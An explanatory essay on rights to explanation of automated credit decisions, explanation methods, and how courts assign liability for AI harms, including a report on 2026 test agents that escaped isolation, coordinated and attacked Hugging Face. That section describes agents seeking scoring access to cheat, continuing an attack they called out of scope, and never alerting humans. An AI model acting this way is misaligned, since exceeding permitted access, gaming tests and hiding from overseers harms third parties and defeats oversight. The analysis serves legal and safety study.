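The report probably wouldn't cover whether the model marks down letters written by women when it runs with this bank's instructions. The assessors have their own priorities, and no outsider could test every customer's use of a model. The bank could try to get that evidence through its contract with the developer. The developer might promise to keep each version of the model for a fixed period and let an agreed assessor run specified tests on a disputed refusal. A small bank would be unlikely to negotiate such terms alone, but a supervisor could ask for them on behalf of all the banks it oversees.

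## What a person refused by an automated decision is owed

Someone refused a loan usually has to argue with the bank alone, whereas a supervisor may be able to negotiate with a developer on behalf of all the banks it oversees. In the European Union, the applicant has a legal right to an explanation. In a 2025 case about a mobile phone contract, the EU's highest court set out what that explanation must contain.

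### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a customer it calls CK. A phone operator had refused her a contract because an automated assessment found her credit standing too poor. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such assessments and had carried out this one, to explain it to her. The firm went to court, arguing that trade secrets protected it from having to say more.

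The firm lost in 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting", and the Austrian court found that this didn't let her understand her score. The Vienna city authorities then declined to enforce the ruling, although the firm had told CK nothing new. CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice exactly what the firm had to disclose.

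The Vienna court also saw clear signs that the firm's information was untrue. The score CK received indicated very good credit, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. Even a clear explanation of the score would not have helped her understand why she was refused.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should get her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert thought she should also get a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the firm's account.

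The Court of Justice didn't adopt this list. It held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated process works and its result. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. Sending them a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because they couldn't readily understand either. The company must explain the process even if it is complex.

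The court based this on the explanation's purpose, which is to help people use their GDPR right to contest certain fully automated decisions. They can't do that effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. The court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. It offered this counterfactual explanation as one possibility for cases like CK's, not as a general rule.

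A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria therefore couldn't keep a law that normally denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. A bank can't comply by sending a clear but false explanation. But the judgment doesn't expressly entitle the applicant to enough information to check the explanation herself, so in a serious dispute an authority or a court would probably have to do it.

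Some national courts used to accept much less. Łukasz Górski notes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that an appeal court in Amsterdam required only the general weights, which are the same for everyone. That no longer seems sufficient, because the explanation must also cover the individual result.

### When each right applies

The GDPR right covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice ruled that an agency's score is itself such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so a bank can't avoid the rule just by having an employee send the refusal letter. But if a loan officer really weighed the score against other evidence, the applicant might not have this right.

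Article 18(8) of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive has a lower threshold, requiring only that the assessment involve automated processing. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), an online magazine article, gives 20 November 2026 as the date from which the directive's rules apply. A consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. She can also give her own view, ask for a person to intervene, and request a review of the decision.

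Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. *Déjà vu?* contrasts this with the GDPR, which focuses on the logic of the automated decision. Article 86 applies even if the decision isn't fully automated, but not where other EU law already provides the same right. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, because the consumer credit directive already provides that right. Article 86 should matter more to job applicants rejected with the help of a recruitment system.

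The starting date of Article 86 is less certain. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in July. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, whose general starting date was 2 August 2026, so lawyers can argue about whether it already applies. Even if it does, it would be hard to use before December 2027, because deployers will depend on information that developers don't have to give them until then. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, a study of cases from across the EU, argues that the questions raised by the GDPR right will come up again under the AI Act.

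In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, cover credit refusals whether or not the decision was automated. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. But the official commentary on the regulation doesn't require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" can be an adequate reason.

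The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation, said in 2022 that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, not from guidance.

| Law | When it applies | What the applicant can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The decision is fully automated, or the lender draws strongly on an automated score | An explanation of how the process used her data and reached its result, and usually a way to contest it |
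| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Automated processing is involved in a credit assessment | An explanation of the assessment, human intervention and a review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A deployer relies on a high-risk system, and no other EU law gives the same right | An explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | A lender refuses credit, whatever method it used | The specific principal reasons |

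### One refusal explained in several ways

Suppose the bank scores applications with a simple formula, counting money in thousands of euros, and approves anyone who reaches 40:

*score = 2 × income − 3 × debt − 10 × missed payments*

| | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 40 | 15 | 1 | 25 |
| The average applicant | 45 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Effect of the difference on the score | −10 | −15 | −10 | −35 |

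The last row is an input attribution, which shows the applicant which facts counted against her and that debt counted most. It also gives her a reason to check the missed payment. But it doesn't show what would have been enough for approval, because it explains the 35 points between her and the average rather than the 15 points she needed.

The attribution also depends on whom the bank compares her with. Under the American commentary, the bank can compare her with all applicants or with those who scored at or just above the cut-off. Suppose people in the second group have an average income of 38, debts of 12 and no missed payments, which gives a score of 40. Compared with them, the applicant gains 4 points on income but loses 9 on debt and 10 on the missed payment. The missed payment is now the main reason for the refusal, and income isn't a reason at all. Both lists of reasons are faithful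 to the formula, and a lender could choose either.

A counterfactual describes what would have changed the decision. She would have been approved with €7,500 more income, €5,000 less debt, or a combination such as €3,000 more income and €3,000 less debt.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell popularised this kind of explanation in a 2018 law journal article, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. Their method searches for an altered application that makes this sum as small as possible:

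*λ × (altered score − required score)² + distance from the real application*

The first part pushes the altered score towards 40, and the second keeps the altered application close to the real one. The computer raises λ until the altered score is close enough to 40.

"Close" depends on how the bank measures distance. In euros, €5,000 less debt is a smaller change than €7,500 more income. Wachter and colleagues preferred to divide each change by how much that input usually varies between people. If incomes typically vary by €15,000 and debts by €5,000, the income change becomes 0.5 and the debt change becomes 1, so the bank would tell her to earn more rather than borrow less.

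Suppose the bank recorded the missed payment by mistake. Correcting the record raises her score from 25 to 35, which is still too low for approval. The correction still helps, because she now needs only €2,500 more income or about €1,700 less debt. The original counterfactuals would not have led her to the mistake, because neither mentioned missed payments.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe a similar case, in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual about her debt-to-income ratio would expose the error, but the bank might give her a different counterfactual. Huang and Grote recommend asking applicants to confirm the data on file. EU law already helps, because the GDPR gives people a separate right to see their data and make sure it is correct, as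 the Court of Justice has pointed out.

In this case the formula itself would be the most useful explanation, because the applicant could use it to work out everything above on a phone. Górski writes that formulas and weights are "not useful for the end user", which is too sweeping for a model with three inputs. The Court of Justice rejected only the "mere communication of a complex mathematical formula". The objection to formulas is stronger for the models banks are likely to use in future. SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, describes credit scoring that relies on correlations among hundreds of interacting variables.

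Even with the formula, she can't tell whether the weights are lawful, why a missed payment should cancel out €5,000 of income, or whether the bank has any evidence for it. If the bank added a penalty for living in a certain postcode, the attribution and the formula would show it accurately, and a counterfactual might show that she would be approved if she moved, but none of them would show whether the penalty is legal.

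Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to use relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate information about a consumer's income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances". Income, debt and missed payments clearly fit this description. The long-sentences rule would be hard to defend, because the length of someone's sentences is not a financial circumstance, even if it helps to predict default.

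### Why common explanations can't show that a refusal was wrong

The applicant may instead complain that the bank misjudged her and that she would have repaid. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that three common kinds of explanation can't establish this.

A loan refusal can be wrong in two ways. The applicant might have repaid the loan, or her data, read correctly, might show that she was likelier to repay than the bank requires. The second claim is easier to argue, because nobody can observe whether she would have repaid a loan she never received.

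The bank's formula illustrates their proof about counterfactuals. Two people each earn €40,000 and have missed one payment. One owes €10,000, scores 40 and gets the loan. The other owes €10,100, scores 39.7 and doesn't. The second person's counterfactual explanation is that they would have got the loan with €100 less debt. Most people would feel that the bank should treat these two alike. If so, one of the decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval.

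The second method, LIME, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one application. Suppose that, in this formula, owing more money raises the applicant's score. If debt in fact makes repayment less likely, as one would expect, and the formula fits well, the model's estimates must be wrong for some applications similar to hers. Its estimate for her may still be right, or the errors may be too small to change any decision.

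The third method, Anchors, looks for a few facts that are enough to determine the model's decision, such as a missed payment together with debts above €12,000. Such a rule may conflict with the applicant's belief that a steady income should be enough for approval. Even if she is right, the conflict proves only that the model makes a wrong decision about someone similar, as almost every model does.

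Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence. One is incorrect data, but only if correcting the data would reverse the decision, so the missed payment recorded by mistake would not overturn the refusal. Another is relevant information that was not in the model's input, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job.

The third kind of evidence is disagreement between models. A bank could train 20 models on the same data, all equally accurate and equally well justified, and find that 13 refuse the applicant and 7 approve her. If refusal is right, 7 models are wrong, and if approval is right, 13 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about her:

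*chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share that approve, share that refuse)*

This is useful evidence that the bank's procedure is unreliable for her, but the 35% doesn't show that her own refusal was a mistake, because the seven models that approve her may be the ones that are wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues find much the same limitation in counterfactuals. The evidence is a good reason for a person to review the case, but not yet to approve the loan.

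Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that justifies starting a review from evidence that justifies overturning a decision. Counterfactuals can justify starting a review. If a model would have approved an applicant had she been a man, with everything else unchanged, she has good grounds to demand one. This holds even if a smaller change would also have reversed the refusal, or if gender was not the main reason for it.

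The applicant may not get the right counterfactual, because the bank can choose which one to send. Advice to earn more is less risky for the bank than admitting that gender affected the decision. Asking for every relevant counterfactual soon requires many tests, because traits must be changed together as well as separately. For example, a model might approve a white man while refusing both white women and black men, so changing only a black woman's race or only her gender would not reverse her refusal. With three protected traits, there are already seven combinations to test.

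Huang and Grote would therefore let applicants ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with a case worker to help them choose the questions. The limit is necessary because enough answers could let someone copy the model or infer private information from it.

Help also matters to a person refused by an automated decision. Employers turned down Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, after he took personality tests. He could have learned from a counterfactual explanation that a better test result would have got him an interview. But to make a case of discrimination, he also had to connect the result to his illness and show that the illness didn't affect his work.

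Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to query the model and to learn how far equally good models disagree. That reading is generous, because the Court of Justice said an account of how different inputs would have changed the result could be sufficient, but didn't say the applicant may choose those inputs. The GDPR more firmly supports letting her submit new evidence, because it gives people who contest a fully automated decision a right to express their point of view.

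### Whether the law should require a justification

Other researchers have asked whether a right to an explanation is worth much. According to SmarterArticles, a 2026 review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most research meant to connect explainable AI with the law fails to do so. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) had already concluded that different areas of law need explanations with different properties, and that existing methods did not fully provide them.

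*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on properties that the AI Act seems to require. SHAP and DiCE, a counterfactual method, both scored 5 for naming only inputs that affected the result. But DiCE scored 1 for stability, so two similar applicants could get quite different advice. ChatGPT drafted the ratings and the researchers changed every one. Because the ratings are judgements based on published research, a bank could use them to choose a method but not to prove that it had obeyed the law.

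Górski makes the strongest demand, which is that a bank relying on a score should set out the facts of the case, the legal and contractual rules, and the argument that leads from them to the refusal. Technical explanations, in Górski's view, create a "regulatory fiction", in which a bank formally complies with the law without helping anyone. Górski compares the bank to a judge in Poland, who can't justify a ruling merely by saying that an expert witness decided. Górski reads the demand into the word "explanation" in the Consumer Credit Directive, which covers the significance and effects of automated processing as well as its logic.

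Official guidance already covers part of what a refused applicant is owed. The data protection guidelines that the Court of Justice relied on advise companies to tell people why the categories of data they use are relevant. To follow that advice for the long-sentences rule, the bank would have to explain what sentence length has to do with repaying a loan, which is the question the applicant most needs answered.

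But Górski is also willing to leave a model's inner workings unexplained and focus on its place in the bank's procedure. That would let a bank pass off a pretext as a justification. The requirement to explain what the bank "actually applied" guards against this, so the bank should give both a justification and a faithful explanation.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) shows one way to check a justification against the law. Its test case is CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme, which must send applicants a notice giving the legal basis for each decision. The researchers used a language model to turn the eligibility rules into logical statements. They encoded the notice and the facts of the case in the same way, then used a program to test whether all the statements could be true together. If they couldn't,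 the program identified the rule the notice had broken.

In a test on 50 appeal cases, this method found violations in notices that looked reasonable and complete to human readers. A failed check means that the notice doesn't justify the decision, though the decision may still be correct. The method works best for rules with clear conditions, such as an income limit. Its weakness is the opposite of SHAP's, because it compares the notice with the law and never examines the model, so a well-written pretext would pass.

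*An Uninterpretable Right* is more pessimistic. It argues that legal explanations presuppose understandable causes and a justification, and that most machine-learning systems can't meaningfully provide either. This seems right about the causes of many models' decisions, but justification seems less of a problem because the bank chose the model and has to justify using it.

### A protected trait that isn't on the form

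Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a neural network that also reads each applicant's occupation and letter. The network infers gender from them and takes 15 points off the score of anyone it identifies as a woman. A new applicant earns €40,000, owes €10,000 and has missed no payments. The old formula would have given her 50 points, but the network gives her 35 and the bank refuses her.

An input attribution would trace the penalty to her occupation and the wording of her letter. A counterfactual could show that €2,500 more income would have been enough. Both would be accurate, and she might well accept the refusal and look for a better-paid job. She can't ask what would have happened if she were a man, because the form has no entry for gender.

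A nurse refused by a bank could ask whether it would have approved her if she had been an electrician. If so, she has reason to be suspicious. But the bank could reply that electricians in its records default less often, and her test doesn't show whether her occupation mattered in itself or as a clue to her gender.

Internal inspection could distinguish the two. An engineer would leave her occupation and letter unchanged, replace only the network's inference about gender with a neutral value, and run the application again. If the score rose to 50, the inference had caused the refusal. If it stayed at 35, the occupation might have mattered in some other way, or the same inference might be stored elsewhere in the network. A positive result would need the checks described earlier, including a repeat by a second team.

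The result could matter legally. If the network had inferred her ethnicity or health instead, the GDPR would restrict a fully automated decision based on it, and a court would have to decide whether an inference inside a network counts. But showing that the network didn't use her gender wouldn't clear the bank, because discrimination law can also forbid a rule that puts women at a disadvantage without using their gender. The best evidence of that is how often the bank refuses women compared with men.

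The applicant can't do any of this inspection herself, and neither can a bank that rents a closed model. A data protection authority is better placed because the GDPR lets it demand the information it needs from the bank and from any company that processes personal data on the bank's behalf, which could include the model's developer. A court could appoint an expert, as the Vienna court did. The procedure for trade secrets would also let the authority or court examine confidential details of the network without the bank having to publish them.

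This route has gaps. The Court of Justice was concerned with information that a company already owes to the person, and it is unclear whether an authority could make a bank or developer run new experiments. Few authorities or courts are likely to have staff who could run them. The experiments also depend on someone having kept the version of the network that made the decision.

If the inspection succeeded, the applicant would need only its conclusion: "The model inferred that you are a woman, and would otherwise have approved you." That sentence is short enough to satisfy the Court of Justice and gives her clear grounds to contest the refusal. It might also help her claim compensation. An attribution graph would add nothing she could use, though the bank's expert would want to see it.

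She would first have to persuade someone to examine the model. Studies of perceived fairness suggest that a polite explanation may make people less inclined to contest a decision, and the advice about her income gave her no reason to suspect anything. Asking a few questions of her own about occupations or the wording of her letter might have given her a reason. The answers wouldn't prove discrimination, but they could be enough to make an authority inspect the model.

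## What a court needs in order to assign responsibility

Suppose an authority inspects the network and finds that the bank would have approved the applicant if the network hadn't inferred that she was a woman. She sues the bank and the software company for compensation. Her evidence is about a network, but a court can only order people and organisations to pay, so she has to connect the finding to something the bank or the software company did or failed to do.

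The rules differ between countries and kinds of claim. In a typical negligence case, the claimant must prove a loss and the first four elements in the table. If she claims that a product was faulty, she must prove a defect instead of a breach of duty. Intent matters only for some claims, such as fraud, and for some penalties.

| Element | What the court asks | What a mechanistic finding could add | What else the claimant needs |
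|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Did this party have to protect the claimant from this kind of loss? | Almost nothing | Statutes, contracts and the relationship between the parties |
| Breach or defect | Was the party careless, or the product less safe than people may expect? | Evidence of a fault in the model | Test records, normal practice and the cost of doing better |
| Causation | Would the loss have happened anyway? | Which internal factor changed the output | What would have happened if the party had acted properly |
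| Foreseeability | Could the party have expected this kind of harm? | Evidence that the fault would affect many cases | Earlier incidents, warnings and what experts knew at the time |
| Intent | Did a person mean to do this, or know that it would happen? | What the model was pursuing | What the people in charge wrote, ordered and decided |

### Duty and breach

Duty is mostly a question of law, and experiments on a network cannot settle it. Negligence law in many countries gives little protection against purely financial losses, so a refused applicant would usually rely on a statute, such as a ban on sex discrimination in lending. That statute may bind the bank but not the software company.

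Judges can extend a duty to a developer without knowing how its model works. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) reviews recent American cases, including *Mobley v. Workday*, which concerns software that screens job applicants. The 2024 ruling only let the applicants continue arguing that the software's maker had acted as the employers' agent, though Hilbert treats the case as a finding of liability.

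To prove a breach, the claimant has to show what a careful party would have done. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a rule of thumb in 1947:

*a party is careless if cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm*

Suppose a developer could inspect a model for €1 million. There is a 10% chance that the model has a serious fault, which would cost €20 million to repair and do €100 million of harm if left unrepaired. Inspection and repair would cost €3 million on average and prevent €10 million of harm, so a careful developer would inspect. This assumes that inspection always finds the fault, but it would still be worthwhile if it found more than one in eight such faults.

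The inspection doesn't necessarily have to be mechanistic. If the bank could have found the gender penalty by testing paired letters, its failure to do so is the obvious breach, and a court would hardly expect it to have traced circuits as well. That could change as the tools improve. In 1932 Hand's court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried radios. If mechanistic inspection became cheap and reliable, a developer couldn't excuse its failure to use it by pointing to competitors who didn't use it either.

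### Causes inside the model and outside it

A court asks whether a party's conduct caused the loss. An engineer who suppresses an internal feature is testing whether that feature caused the output, and the result can differ from the answer to the court's question.

Suppose the network gives an applicant 30 points, but would have given her 45 if it hadn't inferred her gender. The bank approves anyone with at least 40, so the inference decided the outcome. She says the bank was careless because it never tested paired letters. If it had, it might have repaired the network, and she would have got the loan. Or it might have gone back to its old formula, which gives her 35 points, and refused her anyway. The engineer's experiment can't show which of these would have happened, so the court needs evidence about the bank's alternatives, such as whether the software company could have supplied a repair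 in time.

This matters less in a discrimination claim, because treating her worse for being a woman is itself the wrong. It could still affect how much compensation she gets.

Chance complicates causation too. Suppose the model picks its words partly at random. An engineer runs the application 1,000 times as it was and 1,000 times with a neutral value in place of the gender inference. American and English civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not, and the two refusal rates give a minimum for that probability:

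*probability that the inference caused the refusal ≥ (rate with it − rate without it) ÷ rate with it*

If the model refuses her in 60% of the ordinary runs and 20% of the neutral ones, the probability is at least two-thirds, which is enough. If the neutral rate is 40%, the probability is at least one-third, and she needs further evidence. These figures are no more reliable than the intervention.

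When several parties contributed, the court may also have to divide the responsibility. Hilbert recommends the ordinary rules of comparative fault, with joint and several liability when nobody can separate the contributions, which lets the claimant collect the full amount from any one party. Link strengths in an attribution graph measure influence on an output, so they can't determine each party's share, which depends on how badly that party behaved. A small internal influence might be the result of gross carelessness.

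### What a party could foresee and what it knew

Courts usually consider whether a developer could have foreseen the general kind of harm. They rarely require the developer to have predicted everything a language model would write, which is impossible. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides, whose maker chooses how to weight it but not how it lands.

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million weekly users, that is about 630,000 people. A company that knows this figure can't call such users unforeseeable when it decides which safeguards to build, though the estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill.

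A mechanistic finding made after the harm is weak evidence of foreseeability, because a circuit that an expert discovers then may have been undiscoverable earlier. A finding that the developer made before release is much stronger evidence. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto, partly because Ford's own crash tests had shown the danger before the car went on sale. A developer's internal report on a gender feature could be similar evidence.

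This indirect route may well be the most important use of mechanistic findings in court, because it requires less of the science. An American court doesn't treat a document as hearsay if a party offers it only to show that somebody received a warning. The claimant can therefore use the report to prove what the company had been told without proving that the report's method was reliable. She would still need other evidence, such as paired letters, that the fault existed and caused her loss.

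The reliability of the report affects how much it proves about the company's conduct. If the report says only that a feature responds to women's letters, the company has reason to investigate, and it might have behaved well if it tested further and found nothing. A finding that suppressing this feature reverses 4% of refusals is a reason to stop using the model. The claimant also has to show who received the report, whether they had the power to act, and what they did next.

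States already argue this way about ordinary warnings. In the press release *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of disregarding repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. A warning from an interpretability team would fit easily into such a claim.

### The incentive not to look

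If internal findings can prove knowledge, a cautious lawyer might advise a developer not to make them. The developer in the earlier example pays for the harm only if a court holds it responsible. Call the chance of that *q*. Inspection then saves the developer money if:

*€1m + 10% × €20m < 10% × q × €100m*

That is true only if *q* is above 30%. A developer that expects courts to excuse most undiscovered faults will save money by not looking, although the public would be better off if it looked. Punitive damages make this worse, because they usually depend on what the company actually knew. A developer that finds a fault and can't afford to repair it could be in more legal danger than one that never looked.

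The law has partial remedies. Negligence covers what a party should have known, and American courts can treat someone as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. That doesn't help much when a developer has no particular suspicion. American courts also generally refuse to accept a later repair as proof of negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs, but many courts still allow evidence of the investigation that revealed the fault. A company can have its lawyers direct the investigation, which may keep the report confidential, though not the underlying facts.

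The most promising remedy is to make inspection part of reasonable care, which raises *q* for developers that don't inspect. Lawmakers could also limit punitive damages for a developer that finds a fault through inspection and promptly acts on it. A general immunity for internal findings would be a mistake, because it would also protect companies that ignored what they found.

Outside investigators feel the same pressure. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt wrote METR's report on the July break-in at Hugging Face, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They say they knew their work might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

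### Why the agents broke in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Hundreds of agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they did this because they were trying to complete the tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

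Wijk and colleagues tried to find out why the agents joined in. There were far too many transcripts and messages between agents to read, so they had other AI agents label the motives of 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several motives.

According to the labels, 97 of the 100 agents wanted information about how the test was scored or access to the scoring system, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. Only 21 wanted to help the other agents. Understanding the scoring was the main motive for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%, though the two were hard to tell apart. Many tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way, so these agents had a reason to look for ways to cheat.

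Agents often recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One agent called the attack "outside intended scope" but wrote that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but found none that alerted one.

A court would infer a person's motives in much the same way, from words and conduct. But the labels came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they didn't have time to check its labels in detail. The agents' written reasoning may also differ from what drove their behaviour.

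Mechanistic methods could test the main conclusion. Researchers might suppress the features that represent the scoring system, replay the moment when an agent decided to join, and see whether it still joins. They would need the main model. OpenAI says it has deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted access, so a court might still be able to order an examination.

But the agents aren't the defendants. If their aim was to cheat on a test rather than to harm Hugging Face, that doesn't show whether OpenAI was careless. Finding out how they got into the habit of cheating would help more, because OpenAI chose how to train them.

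Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI did not allow them to investigate how the behaviour originated in training or how effective the safeguards were. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for later inquiries to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI found training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. Researchers could compare copies of the model saved before and after those rewards, and test whether the internal features that changed also contributed to the attack. If they did, that would connect the attack to how OpenAI trained the model.

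### What California alleges

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for unfair business practices and public nuisance. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* bases the case on the company's conduct. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave deceptively and destructively, removed safeguards during testing, and put the models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies while assuring the public that it strictly controlled testing.

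None of these allegations requires an explanation of the models' internal features. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta as saying at a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines."

The most useful evidence so far is a sequence of dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Source |
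|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed that models in testing were reaching the open internet | The Next Web |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation need not stop | The Next Web |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI investigated an outage that agents had caused, paused some evaluations, replaced the affected system and approved a restart | Wijk and colleagues |
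| 8–13 July | Agents in the new tests began communicating and attacked Hugging Face | Wijk and colleagues |

California says OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs. Staff who ignored a sign would have known about the danger, while those who missed it may only have been careless. Whether they knew could be important to the nuisance claim. In a 2017 case about lead paint, a California appeal court asked whether the manufacturers had actually known of the hazard when they promoted the paint.

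The events of early July could help either side. OpenAI can say that it took the problem seriously and tried to fix it before continuing. The state can say that the company had just seen its agents defeat one set of controls and should have watched the next tests closely. A court would want to know what the people who approved the restart had been told, which it could not learn by studying the model.

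Some of the strongest evidence that better precautions were available comes from OpenAI itself. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states in a heading that the guardrails OpenAI uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues also think the filters OpenAI had switched off would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

OpenAI could reply that it can't measure a model's capabilities with the filters on. That is a good reason to switch them off, but also to strengthen the other barriers. Engineers could replay the transcripts through the guardrails to see when an alarm would have sounded, which would test causation without interpreting the network. The state would still have to show that somebody would have acted on the alarm, since on-call staff had let an evaluation continue after the June alarm.

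The Next Web reports that OpenAI concedes some early signals could, "with the benefit of hindsight", have led to an earlier response. That isn't an admission of negligence, because a court has to judge what was reasonable at the time. The state also claims that OpenAI has lost control of its agents more than 80 times. This supports an order to change future testing, but it proves little about July unless some of the incidents came earlier and somebody responsible knew of them.

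Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit singles OpenAI out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to reports the company had published and safeguards it had since strengthened. The court hasn't ruled on any of this.

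The state has also struggled to get evidence. It served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and now complains that it received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If a state government can't easily get a developer's incident records, a refused loan applicant has little hope of getting a model's internal features.

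### Proposals for tracing culpability

Several proposals from 2026 try to connect an AI system's behaviour to human fault without making the system a legal person. Hilbert's, the broadest, divides the making and use of a model into five layers: choosing the objective, training, deployment, use, and care after deployment. People make deliberate choices at every layer, so a court can ask who made the relevant choice, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and what share of the blame each person deserves.

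This helpful checklist gives the loan applicant a reason to look at both the software company's training and the bank's cut-off. Hilbert's use of "intention" is less convincing. Hilbert quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that people intend the means they take to their chosen end, and applies it to the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI's staff chose the objective and the testing environment, not the break-in, which the agents found themselves. The better case against OpenAI, which doesn't depend on intention, is that it should have foreseen the danger.

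*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) begins with a harder example. A user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates other agents that copy protected material on a huge scale. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user and the developer can each say they neither ordered nor expected the copying. Mukherjee and Chang compare this to a problem in Roman law, where slaves could trade but weren't legal persons. A master was fully liable for a transaction he had ordered. For other transactions, he was liable only up to the value of the fund he had given the slave to manage.

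They propose that courts examine three observable characteristics of an AI system as stand-ins for what a court would look for in a person. The system's pursuit of goals stands in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. The court would then put these into a causal graph with the developer, the company that fine-tuned the system, the deployer and the user, and use the graph to divide the blame.

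Mechanistic work could contribute most to the second characteristic, by testing whether a system represented a harmful result before it acted. But evidence that the system foresaw a harm doesn't show that its developer did. Even if an agent knew that it was copying protected material, the court still has to ask whether the developer could have expected an agent like this one to do so. By contrast, people choose a system's safety features, so those features are direct evidence of how careful those people were.

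Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, would measure how far a system behaves as if it had intentions. Assessors watch it perform tasks and give it 0 to 4 points each for purpose, foresight, volition, persistence over time, and coherence. The average sets one of five levels, and a higher level calls for more human oversight:

*score = (purpose + foresight + volition + persistence + coherence) ÷ 5*

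In their example, a system that drafts and revises contracts scores about 3.0, which puts it in the second-highest level, so a lawyer should approve its most important clauses. The equal weights are hard to defend. A system with zero for foresight and full marks for everything else would score 3.2 and land in the same level, although an agent that pursues goals without anticipating the consequences needs quite different safeguards.

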